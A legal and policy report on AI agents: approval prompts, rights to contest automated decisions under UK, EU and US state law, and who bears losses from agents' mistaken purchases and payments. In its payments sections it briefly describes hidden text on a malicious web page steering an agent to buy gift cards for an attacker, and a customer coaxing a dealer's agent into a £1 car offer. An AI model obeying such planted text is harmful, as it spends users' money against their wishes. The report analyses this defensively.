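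Users should be able to find out which actions fall in which tier. Of the 63 research papers and technical documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, only six clearly showed where the checks were. Moving an action to a lower tier also matters legally because, according to Legal 500, an update that reduces human oversight can change how the law applies even if the product's purpose stays the same.

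### Do prompts defeat the purpose of delegating?

People use agents to save work, and an agent that keeps asking questions saves them less of it. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' early interviews would rather have done the task alone than check every step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that constant supervision wears down the attention people need to do it.

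This argument is much stronger against frequent prompts than against occasional ones. Seven of the eight people in those interviews were also unhappy with checking only at the end, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves want interruptions at carefully chosen points. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Plans may need changing more often, but people do engage when they have a real choice to make.

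Agents should save prompts for choices that depend on something only the user knows. Software can't tell whether a traveller would rather pay £40 more for a ticket she can cancel if she has never said so. This limits the stronger version of the objection, that software now checks actions better than people do, as in Anthropic's test. The objection may well be right for dangerous computer commands, and software can also compare a ticket's date with the one in the request.

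### What a click proves

Media Drum World warns that a user who approves a wrong order may find it harder to argue that the mistake wasn't hers. Her approval is relevant evidence, but it shouldn't by itself end her right to contest the purchase.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that someone's key signed an approval from proof that the person understood and intended what followed. Current technology can provide only the first. A fingerprint shows that the traveller approved something, but not that she agreed to travel on Saturday, because the prompt left out the date. Anthropic's automated check has the same problem. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent.

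Treating every click as final would also encourage developers to protect themselves by adding more prompts, even though this would make people read each one less carefully. If an approval covered only what the prompt clearly showed, developers would have a reason to ask less often and show more in each prompt.

A click to approve a purchase should carry some weight, because otherwise people could approve carelessly, or change their minds and blame the agent. A reviewer should give the click more weight if the prompt clearly displayed the disputed detail, the user had time to read it, and it didn't come after dozens of trivial requests. Someone who approved a page reading "Saturday, non-refundable" in large type has a weak case, but she should still be able to make it. Her approval shouldn't count against her companion at all, because nobody asked him.

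## Which laws give people a right to contest?

The UK and the EU give people a right to contest some automated decisions, and Colorado and California will start applying similar rules on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly cover serious decisions, such as refusing someone a loan or a job, and several apply only if no human played a meaningful part, which leaves out much of what agents do.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can demand | Time limit | Enforcement |
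|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant and solely automated | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention, reconsideration | One month, plus two for complex or multiple requests | ICO; courts |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Significant and solely automated | Human intervention, a chance to respond, reconsideration | One month, plus two for complex or multiple requests | National data protection authorities; courts |
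| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant and based on a listed high-risk AI system | An explanation | None stated | National authorities |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Consequential, with technology materially influencing the outcome | An explanation, correction of wrong data, human review where "commercially reasonable" | 30 days for the explanation | State attorney general |
| California privacy regulations | Significant, with technology replacing or largely replacing human judgement | An opt-out or a human appeal, and an explanation | 45 days for the explanation, extendable to 90 | State privacy agency; attorney general |

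### The UK

UK law used to ban most significant decisions that were solely automated, meaning that no human was meaningfully involved. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* reversed this. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, have generally allowed such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles don't apply to decisions made before that date.

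A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a "similarly significant effect". The organisation must then have measures that:

- give the person information about the decision
- let her make representations, which means putting her side of the case
- let her have a human at the organisation intervene
- let her contest the decision

The Act doesn't explain what these involve, but draft guidance in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) fills in much of the detail (ADM stands for automated decision-making). A general privacy notice is not enough. Someone refused a loan, for example, might need to know which data the system used, what period the data covered and which risk factors it found. The organisation must also explain how to challenge the decision, and should do so when it delivers the decision. Human intervention means a review that could change the outcome.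 Spot checks don't count, because the person affected must be able to start the review herself. The draft gives much less detail on how contesting a decision differs from asking for human intervention, and notes that people will often do both at once.

The organisation has to act on a challenge without undue delay and within a month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several requests. A passenger can probably wait that long for a refund, but someone may be unable to pay her rent in the meantime if a fraud system freezes her bank account. The ICO lists such a freeze as an example of a decision that can be significant.

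Stricter rules apply to health data and other sensitive categories. An organisation can make a solely automated decision using such data only with the person's explicit consent, or if the law or a contract requires the decision and there is a substantial public interest. With Parliament's approval, but without a new Act, ministers can also specify that a type of human involvement is or isn't meaningful, or that a type of decision does or doesn't have a similarly significant effect. They could therefore bring agents' decisions clearly within the law or take them out of it.

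The ICO's guidance isn't final. A consultation on it closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version would follow in the summer. But the ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in development, gives winter 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still describes its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect until 2027. Organisations already have to provide the four safeguards, but the ICO could still change its guidance on what those safeguards require.

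The ICO can fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and people can also go to court. However, the ICO may not act on an individual complaint. In June, critics threatened it with legal action for allegedly ignoring thousands of data protection complaints, and compared its new system for sorting them to a "digital bin", according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026).

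### The EU's GDPR

The original Article 22 still applies in the EU. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that EU data protection authorities read it as a ban on significant decisions made solely by automated means, whether or not anyone objects. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

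Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made the article more useful. In the first case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, SCHUFA could have kept denying that it had decided anything, while the lender could have said that it didn't know how the score was calculated.

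The other case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person can see. Three months later, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

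The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how different data about her would have changed the result. That would help her more with recourse than with contesting the decision.

Breaches can lead to large fines. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, describes a fine announced in October 2026. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while locked out. The case started when a human rights organisation submitted complaints for 171 French drivers. Uber has since stopped the practice and has appealed against the fine.

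The fine gives other companies a strong reason to comply, but it doesn't compensate the drivers, who would have to claim damages separately. It also came four to eight years after the incidents of 2018 to 2022, too late to help drivers who couldn't pay their bills and needed a review within a week.

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital laws. It would present Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the wider proposal on 21 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament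 agrees a position, so the current article still applies.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people dealing with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A passenger should therefore be able to tell that an AI agent is handling her refund request, but the article doesn't give her a way to challenge the decision.

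Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person demand an explanation of a significant decision that a deployer based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, if she considers that the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but she can't demand that anyone reconsider it. Annex III includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, but not ordinary refunds.

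Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR entitles people to an explanation of solely automated decisions, but its Article 22 doesn't cover decisions a human makes with an AI system's help, so Article 86 matters most for those.

Commentators disagree about whether people can use Article 86 yet. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, moved the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 by postponing rules in Chapter III, which deals with high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The counterargument is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that defines them is in Chapter III. If that rule doesn't apply yet, arguably no system is legally high-risk yet.

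The literal reading seems stronger, because lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 by name and didn't. But a company could reasonably argue the opposite until a court settles the question. The right is also hard to use before December 2027, because the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them is in Chapter III and doesn't start until then. Someone could have a right to an explanation without knowing that an AI system had helped make the decision.

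### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it with SB 26-189 before the original law took effect. The new law covers decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. It applies if automated technology materially influenced the outcome, even if a human made the final decision. Businesses must tell people that they are using the technology. After an unfavourable decision, people can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review.

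The business has to provide that review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". This could excuse a small landlord who has no one available to review decisions. It could also let a large company argue that reviewing thousands of rejected job applications would cost too much, even though a recurring error in a system that rejects thousands of people would do a lot of harm. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a rejected applicant can't sue under it.

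California's rules cover a similar list of decisions, but only where technology replaces or largely replaces human judgement. Min confirms in *The ADM moment* that from 1 January businesses must give notice before using the technology, explain the outcome, and offer either an opt-out or a human appeal. An opt-out lets a person refuse to have the system make the decision, while an appeal lets her challenge the decision only after the system has made it, before a reviewer with the authority to overturn it.

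The business chooses whether to offer an appeal or an opt-out. An appeal is probably cheaper, because only people who are unhappy with the result will use it. An opt-out protects people from errors they would never have noticed, but they have to decide before they know whether the result will be in their favor. Employers don't have to offer either for some hiring and work allocation decisions if their system works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

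### Brazil and Australia

Brazil's data protection law covers a broader range of decisions than the UK's, but its protection is weaker because the reviewer doesn't have to be human. Article 20 lets people request a review of any solely automated decision that affects their interests, even if the effect isn't significant, so a refused refund could qualify. Brazil's legislature removed the requirement for a human reviewer in 2019, and the president vetoed an attempt to restore part of it. A company could therefore have one AI agent review another's decisions, which would be quick and cheap. But if both agents use the same model, they may well make the same mistake.

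Australia is starting with disclosure. Min reports that from 10 December 2026, organisations must explain in their privacy policies how computer programs use personal information to make, or "substantially contribute to", significant decisions. The rule covers many decisions that UK law leaves out because a human was involved. But it doesn't require anyone to notify the individual or review the decision, so it mainly helps journalists, researchers and regulators, who are most likely to read a privacy policy.

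### Do these laws cover agents?

Data protection authorities say their existing rules apply to agents. LSDI's *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana* reports that the November resolution of their international body, the Global Privacy Assembly, affirms organisations' data protection duties and stresses human oversight. Canada's privacy commissioner sponsored the resolution, and Hong Kong's regulator helped to draft it. According to HK01's *私隱公署打擊「起底」奪全球執法大獎 牽頭草擬代理式AI私隱決議* (2026), the resolution urges organisations to consider privacy risks when they design or use agents, and encourages developers to find new ways to address them. The Assembly's resolutions aren't binding, so this one doesn't give anyone a new right to contest.

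The UK's new articles cover only some decisions. To use the four safeguards against the rail company's refusal, the traveller would have to show that the company's agent made a decision about her, that the decision was significant, and that no human was meaningfully involved.

Whether an agent made a decision depends on how it works. Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a decision involves evaluating personal information. A system that applies a fixed rule doesn't make a decision, because a human has already made it. The ICO's example is a shop's payment system that accepts some types of card and rejects others. If the rail company's software automatically refuses every refund on a certain fare, the safeguards don't apply. If an agent reads the traveller's complaint, looks at her past bookings and considers whether to make an exception, it probably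 is making a decision. A company that replaces a fixed rule with an agent could therefore make the safeguards apply to its refunds.

### Decisions too small to count

The refusal is less likely to be significant, since losing £45 is less serious than losing a job. It may also have no legal effect, because the traveller keeps whatever right to a refund she had before. An agent that cancelled her ticket would more clearly have a legal effect, because it would change her contract.

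But the ICO says that if a decision might significantly affect some people, an organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it can confidently tell them apart. The rail company doesn't know which of its passengers would go short of food without £45, so this advice could cover all of them. The Austrian case over a €10 phone contract also shows that an automated decision can matter legally even when the sum is small. Still, a refused phone contract can cut someone off from a service they need, and a court might treat a train ticket differently.

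The laws in Colorado and California don't help with refunds, because their lists of covered decisions leave out ordinary purchases. Leaving them out makes sense for a single small refund but not for thousands, since an agent that wrongly refuses 10,000 refunds of £45 costs passengers £450,000.

### Chains of steps

An agent's decision can also be hard to locate. Suppose one agent at an online marketplace flags a seller's message as suspicious, another lowers her trust rating because of the flag, and a third suspends every account with a low rating. The flag has no effect on its own, and the suspension looks like the routine application of a rule, but she loses her business because of the two together.

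The ICO's October call for evidence deals with this directly. Legal 500 reports that organisations have to assess the whole workflow, because several decisions can together have a significant effect. Human involvement at one point doesn't necessarily make the whole process human. The SCHUFA ruling supports a similar approach in the EU. If the suspension relies heavily on the trust rating, the rating may itself be a decision that the seller can contest.

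It may be less clear whom the seller should contest the suspension with. The company that built the agents might say it is responsible only for developing them, and the marketplace might say it doesn't control how they work. The ICO wants a broad interpretation of "controller", the legal term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A company that sets an agent's permissions and access may be a controller. The seller can reasonably start with the marketplace, which suspended her account, but the marketplace will struggle to explain the suspension if it can't trace the decision back to the flag.

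### Nominal human involvement

The four UK safeguards don't apply when a human is meaningfully involved in the decision, so organisations have a reason to add a human and claim that the person made it. In its draft, the ICO tries to prevent this by saying that the human should review the decision before it takes effect, understand the system, consider the relevant facts and have the authority to change the outcome. Designing the system or entering the data isn't enough. An HR manager who looks at clocking-in records before deciding to warn an employee about lateness would count as meaningfully involved.

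A clerk who confirms 200 refund refusals an hour has 18 seconds for each, so the decisions would almost certainly still count as automated. But a passenger who is refused sees only a letter signed by a member of staff, and she can't tell whether the clerk read her complaint. The company also decides, at least at first, whether its process counts as automated.

The ICO found that many employers using automated recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions with fewer safeguards than they need, as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the EDPB has chosen automated recruitment for joint enforcement in 2027.

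Colorado's law and the AI Act's Article 86 avoid much of this problem because they also cover decisions in which AI assists a human. A company can't escape these laws just by having an employee approve the decision, and the person affected doesn't have to prove how carefully the employee read the file. Companies can still argue about whether a system "materially influenced" a decision.

### Personal use

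Data protection law in the UK and the EU doesn't apply to what individuals do for purely personal or household reasons. Suppose a couple ask their AI agent to pick a babysitter from ten applicants, and it rejects one because it has confused her with someone else. A childcare agency that did this might have to explain and reconsider the decision, but the couple probably wouldn't.

Requiring every family to set up an appeals process would be excessive, but the exemption doesn't cover the companies involved. According to the GDPR's recitals, which explain its purpose, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for people's personal use of data. The agent's developer may therefore have duties to the babysitter. Legal 500 reports that the ICO also says a user's instruction doesn't give an agent a lawful basis for everything it then does with personal data. It remains unclear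 whether the developer decided to reject her, since the couple set the task and could have picked someone else.

The exemption has limits for users too. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled in *Ryneš* that using a home security camera that also filmed the street wasn't a purely personal activity. By similar reasoning, a traveller whose agent sends another person's health details to a hotel might fall outside the exemption. But few people would want data protection law to apply to everyone who books a room for a friend, and a regulator would do better to pursue the developer.

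### People nobody notifies

The traveller's agent put her companion's health details in a hotel's booking form. Every right to contest described above requires a decision, and no one has made a decision about him, so he has to rely on other parts of data protection law.

If the hotel keeps his details, it generally has to tell him within a month that it has them and where they came from, unless an exception applies, such as when contacting him would take disproportionate effort. He can also ask the hotel what it holds about him and ask it to delete the health note. But he would have to suspect something before asking, and the hotel may not know that an agent filled in the traveller's booking form. Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't help him, because it protects people who deal with an AI system directly. If the agent phones the hotel, the receptionist should find out that it is an AI, but the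 guest they are discussing might not.

### Individual rights or system-wide duties?

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) makes the best-known case for an individual right. It observes that US proposals for regulating AI had mostly focused on checking systems in advance, and argues for adding a right to contest, based on the American tradition of due process. Testing a whole system can show that it is usually accurate, but not that it was right about a particular person, who often has relevant information that the system lacks. That person may also deserve a hearing even if it doesn't change the result, because the decision affects their life.

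Laws that give people a right to contest decisions differ in whether they set out exact steps and deadlines or state a general standard, and in whether they provide only a procedure or also say what counts as a wrong decision. Article 22 of the GDPR lets a person contest a decision but doesn't say what the company must do next or when it must reverse the decision, so a company could hear every challenge and reject them all.

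The main argument against relying on individual rights is that they leave too much work to the people affected. Edwards and Veale (2017) argue in *Slave to the Algorithm?* that individuals usually lack the time, resources and expertise to make good use of such rights. They point to other GDPR tools, such as impact assessments and certification. The argument is particularly strong for agents, whose errors are often small and tend to recur. Suppose an agent misreads one type of fare and wrongly refuses 1,000 passengers £45 each. If 20 of them contest the refusal and win, the company repays £900 and keeps £44,100. An audit that found the fault could lead to refunds for all 1,000.

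System-wide duties, such as audits, can have the same loophole as the right to contest. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

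Individual rights and oversight of whole systems can also support each other. In the Uber case, 171 individual complaints led to an investigation of the whole system. An audit might have prompted that investigation years earlier, but evidently none did. California requires businesses both to assess the risks of their systems and to offer an opt-out or appeal. Colorado's 2024 law, by contrast, would have required impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but SB 26-189 dropped these duties while keeping rights for individuals.

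Whether the right to contest a decision matters more than checks on the agent depends on the size of the loss and on whether the same error affects other people. A driver who has lost his income has a strong reason to contest the decision, and the facts of his case may be unlike anyone else's. Few passengers will spend an evening arguing over £45, so they depend more on somebody checking the agent. The companion depends almost entirely on such checks. A regulator could test whether popular agents put unnecessary health details into booking forms and order developers to fix those that do, even if he never finds out what happened.

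## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake?

Legal rights to contest an automated decision rarely cover a purchase as small as a £45 train ticket, so disputes over such purchases usually depend on consumer, contract and payment law. If a company's agent misleads a customer or wrongly refuses a refund, the company generally has to pay. If a user's own agent buys the wrong thing, the user generally pays, unless she can return it or her card company refunds her.

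### When a company's agent is wrong

Under the CMA's March 2026 guidance, a business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers.

In one example from the CMA, an agent processes refunds. It has to respect customers' statutory rights, such as the right to return faulty goods, and any better terms the company offers. If a shop allows 60 days for returns but its agent sometimes applies a shorter limit, the CMA expects an experienced person to notice this when reviewing the agent's conversations, and the shop to correct the agent quickly.

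A wrong refusal doesn't remove the customer's right to the money. If the traveller's Saturday train never ran, the rail company owes her £45 whatever its agent told her, and she can take the company to court for it.

Wrong information is a harder problem because the customer may be relying on a right that never existed. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt booked flights after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him he could claim a cheaper bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying the ticket, but the airline didn't allow claims after travel. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88, based on the gap between the two fares, plus interest and fees.

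The decision doesn't bind other courts, but a German court took a similar view two weeks later. An online business directory's software had wrongly listed a company as about to lose its registration for lack of assets. The regional court in Kiel held the directory responsible because it had chosen to rely on the software.

A UK customer may not have to prove negligence. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about a service can become part of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. If the rail company's agent wrongly tells the traveller that a ticket is refundable, and she buys it because of that, she may be able to hold the company to what the agent said. But someone who coaxes a car dealer's agent into offering a new car for £1 is unlikely to get the car, because English courts don't enforce a deal when the buyer knew that the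 seller had made a mistake about the price.

Developers may sometimes also be liable. In July 2024 a US federal court let a discrimination claim proceed against Workday, whose software screened job applicants for employers, on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. The court didn't decide whether Workday had done anything wrong. For a customer seeking a refund, the deployer is still the obvious company to pursue, because she knows who it is and it has her money.

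### When the user's own agent buys the wrong thing

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be a party to a sale or owe anyone money. Contract law usually treats its actions as those of the person using it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which 49 US states have adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed the terms.

English courts look at how an order would have appeared to a reasonable seller. The rail company received an ordinary order for a Saturday ticket and a valid payment. It had no reason to suspect that the traveller wanted to travel on Friday, so the contract is for Saturday.

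Courts are more willing to undo a mistaken contract if the other side knew about the mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal applied this principle to software. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange had led programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange then reversed the trades. No human knew about the trades when they happened, so the court considered what the programmer on the winning side knew when he wrote his program. He didn't know that other traders would be making a mistake, so the exchange had no right to reverse the trades.

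This approach fits AI agents poorly. The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, meaning they always did the same thing given the same input, but a language model's programmers can't know in advance what it will do on every hotel's website.

The UN's 2024 model law on automated contracting suggests a different test. A seller can't rely on an agent's action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the seller knew this or should have known. A shop that accepted a household agent's order for 1,000 light bulbs might fail this test, but the rail company would pass. The model law has no force until a country adopts it.

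### Can she undo the purchase?

Section 10 of UETA lets someone who makes a mistake while dealing with a seller's automated system cancel the transaction if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She must tell the seller promptly, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have used or benefited from it. The seller can't remove this right in its terms. For example, a person who types 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page could use this rule.

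The rule covers errors "made by the individual", so it is much less likely to help if her agent types the 100. Many shops also show the basket before payment, so they do offer a chance to correct the order, even if only the agent sees the basket.

Another provision of Section 10 may be more useful. If the buyer and seller agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors, and the buyer followed it but the seller skipped a step that would have caught the error, the buyer can cancel. Some new payment systems for agents require the seller to compare each purchase with the user's limits, and this check could arguably count as such a procedure.

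Cancellation rights are simpler because the buyer doesn't have to prove that anyone made a mistake. In the UK, the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 usually let people cancel an online purchase of goods within 14 days of delivery, for any reason. A buyer whose agent ordered the wrong coat would get her money back, apart from the postage. If the seller never tells her about this right, she can have up to 12 more months to cancel. It is unclear whether telling her agent counts as telling her.

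The right to cancel doesn't cover train tickets or hotel rooms for specific dates, so it doesn't help the traveller. Americans have no general right to cancel online purchases, so they depend on each shop's returns policy.

### Was the payment authorised?

A user who can't undo a purchase may still be able to get her money back from her bank. This usually depends on whether she authorised the payment. In the UK, the payment firm generally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but it is unclear who bears the loss from an agent's errors.

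Suppose a user tells her agent to spend no more than \$200 and it spends \$300. US law may still treat the payment as authorised. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, explains that under Regulation E, which covers electronic payments from bank accounts, a user who gives an agent her payment credentials is presumed to have authorised what it does with them, even if it exceeds her instructions. She would remain responsible for later payments until she told the bank that she had withdrawn the agent's authority. The credit card rules in Regulation Z arguably lead to the same result because they recognise apparent authority, which is authority that an agent only seems to have.

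The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 are somewhat better for the user. The bank has to prove that she consented to a payment she disputes, and a record that someone used her card isn't necessarily enough. The bank can still refuse a refund if she was grossly negligent with her card details. It is unclear whether giving those details to a well-known agent could count as gross negligence.

A payment within the limits is harder to dispute. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight matching every instruction, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck her bags. The ticket is useless, but she probably authorised the payment. FBT Gibbons' *The payment infrastructure layer*, also from a law firm, gives a more ordinary example of a replacement filter that is the wrong type and costs twice what it should. The firm says the buyer may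 have no rights under Regulation E, because lawmakers wrote the rules for payments that a consumer either authorised or did not.

Someone whose agent makes a mistake may do better with a US credit card. Regulation Z lets cardholders dispute charges for goods or services they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin warns that this also gives people who merely dislike their agent's choice a reason to call it a delivery problem. The merchant usually ends up paying, even if it sent exactly what the agent ordered.

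British credit cards offer less protection in this situation. Downes considers it uncertain whether Section 75 covers purchases made within an AI platform. Even if it does, it applies only when the seller breaches the contract or makes a false statement. The rail company did neither, because it sold the traveller the Saturday ticket that her agent requested.

Hidden text creates a third kind of dispute. Suppose hidden text on a malicious web page makes an agent buy gift cards for an attacker, within the user's spending limit. The payment looks authorised, although the user never wanted it. Regulation E protects a consumer if a thief obtains her card or password by fraud and uses it, but this attacker never had either and only influenced an agent that did.

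UK banks have had to reimburse most victims of bank transfer fraud since October 2024. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, up to £85,000, as the law firm Freshfields (2026) explains. Those rules deal with fraudsters who deceive a person, so they don't clearly cover a deceived agent. They also exclude card payments, which Muse uses.

Who bears the loss can depend more on the method of payment than on the reason for the mistake. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay instantly in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency. Users have no right to reverse an x402 payment, so anyone who lets an agent pay this way gives up the limited protections that come with a card.

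### How payment systems record consent

Card networks have started to require evidence of what users allow their agents to do. Under Visa's system, a user sets an instruction, confirms it with a passkey (such as a fingerprint on a phone), and can later change or cancel it. Goodwin reports that companies offering agent payments through Visa must register, enforce the user's limits and keep records of each transaction. Visa added explicit rules on agents in April 2026, while Mastercard's public transaction rules still don't mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons.

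These controls don't necessarily help a user get her money back. According to TinyFish's newsletter article *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The rules also require companies to keep the order confirmation for 120 days. The confirmation would show that the traveller's agent bought a Saturday ticket, but not that she had asked for a Friday one.

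Card payment disputes use standard reason codes, such as one for fraud. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* points out that neither Visa's public guide nor Mastercard's has a code for an agent's mistake. A user has to choose the nearest existing code, which may not describe what went wrong.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed, keeps a fuller record. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two signed documents called mandates. One proves to the seller that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and the other proves to the payment firms that the agent may pay for them. The user approves both on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, so the agent can't misrepresent what the user is signing.

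If the user is present, she sees the final basket and approves it. Otherwise she signs limits in advance, such as one ticket for Friday under £60, and the agent later signs a purchase that fits them. These advance mandates should expire as soon as the task allows. The seller must check the basket against the limits and reject it if it breaks one. The seller and payment firm return signed receipts, which they can later produce as evidence along with the mandates.

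With a Friday limit in place, a Saturday ticket would fail the seller's check, and the traveller would never have to dispute it. If the seller accepted the order anyway, the documents would prove its mistake. The one-hour connection would pass unless the traveller had set a minimum time between flights, and if it passed, the signed limits would be evidence for the seller. FBT Gibbons says AP2's mandates counter hidden text that changes an agent's instructions. They would stop an attacker from exceeding the user's limits, but the attacker could still steer the agent to an overpriced shop for a purchase within those limits.

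AP2 also has a weakness at the start, because the shopping agent drafts the mandate. If the traveller's agent misread Friday as Saturday, it would ask her to approve a Saturday ticket. The trusted surface would help only if it showed the date clearly and she noticed the mistake. Otherwise, she could sign a mandate that supports the wrong purchase.

*When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes Verifiable Intent, a compatible system from Mastercard and Google that is meant to record the consumer's specific instructions as well as the purchase. If the system stores the consumer's own words, and not only the agent's version of them, it should be easier to prove that the agent misread them.

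Even a perfect record of what an agent did doesn't prove that it did what the user wanted, as Stone (2026) points out in *ADRP*, a proposed protocol for disputes between agents. AP2 doesn't attempt to settle such disputes, and it leaves others to decide how long to keep the mandates.

### What the FCA has told firms and consumers

The FCA set out its position on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The Paypers reports that the FCA wants financial firms to work out how to recognise an agent, what consents are in place, what the agent may do, and how customers can get help if something goes wrong. Firms should also consider the liabilities they could take on by accepting an agent's payment instructions. They remain responsible for their own compliance even if someone else supplies the AI.

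The FCA told consumers to make sure they understand what protections they have, "if any", according to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026). This advice is hard to follow when specialist lawyers can't say who would be liable for an agent's error. A bank could help by telling its customers, before they connect a card to an agent, whether it would refund a purchase the agent made against their instructions.

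The FCA also warned that a company can't avoid financial regulation by calling itself a technology provider. If a developer's agent provides a payment service, the developer may need FCA authorisation and could then be directly responsible for refunding unauthorised payments. Meta's Muse can't yet read bank statements or give personalised financial guidance in the UK. Meta wants to connect it to banking services after talking to regulators and obtaining any necessary licences.

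The rules may change. In March the FCA said it would consider whether agent payments need new regulation (Payment Expert, 2026). In October it promised to work with industry and AI developers on a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026).

The FCA's live tests will provide some evidence, though perhaps not on the hardest cases. GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes a test in which an agent helped people set up donations to the food bank charity Trussell. The donors confirmed the payments themselves, so the test can't show what happens when an agent buys the wrong thing on its own. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in early 2027.

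### What the companies' terms offer

Target, a US retailer, puts the risk on its customers. Its terms treat purchases made by Google's Gemini agent as "transactions authorized by you" if the customer has authorised the agent to shop there, as Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*. They also make the customer responsible for reviewing what the agent does. Target says its normal returns policy still applies, so the terms matter most for items that can't be returned. Walmart warns customers that its own assistant can misunderstand them and tells them to check their purchases.

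Developers tend to limit their liability. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, which predate Dots, capped it at \$100 or what the user had paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever was higher. Someone paying \$20 a month could have claimed no more than \$240, even if an agent had wasted \$2,000 on flights.

The UK's Consumer Rights Act restricts such terms. A company that sells a service has to provide it with reasonable care and skill, and it can't exclude this duty or cap its liability below the price the customer paid. A higher cap still has to be fair. A subscriber could argue that a company falls short of reasonable care if its agent changes Friday to Saturday and then leaves the date off the approval prompt. This argument might also be worth trying against Meta, whose revised UK terms the CMA has called fairer. The position is less clear, though, if the user pays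 nothing for the agent.

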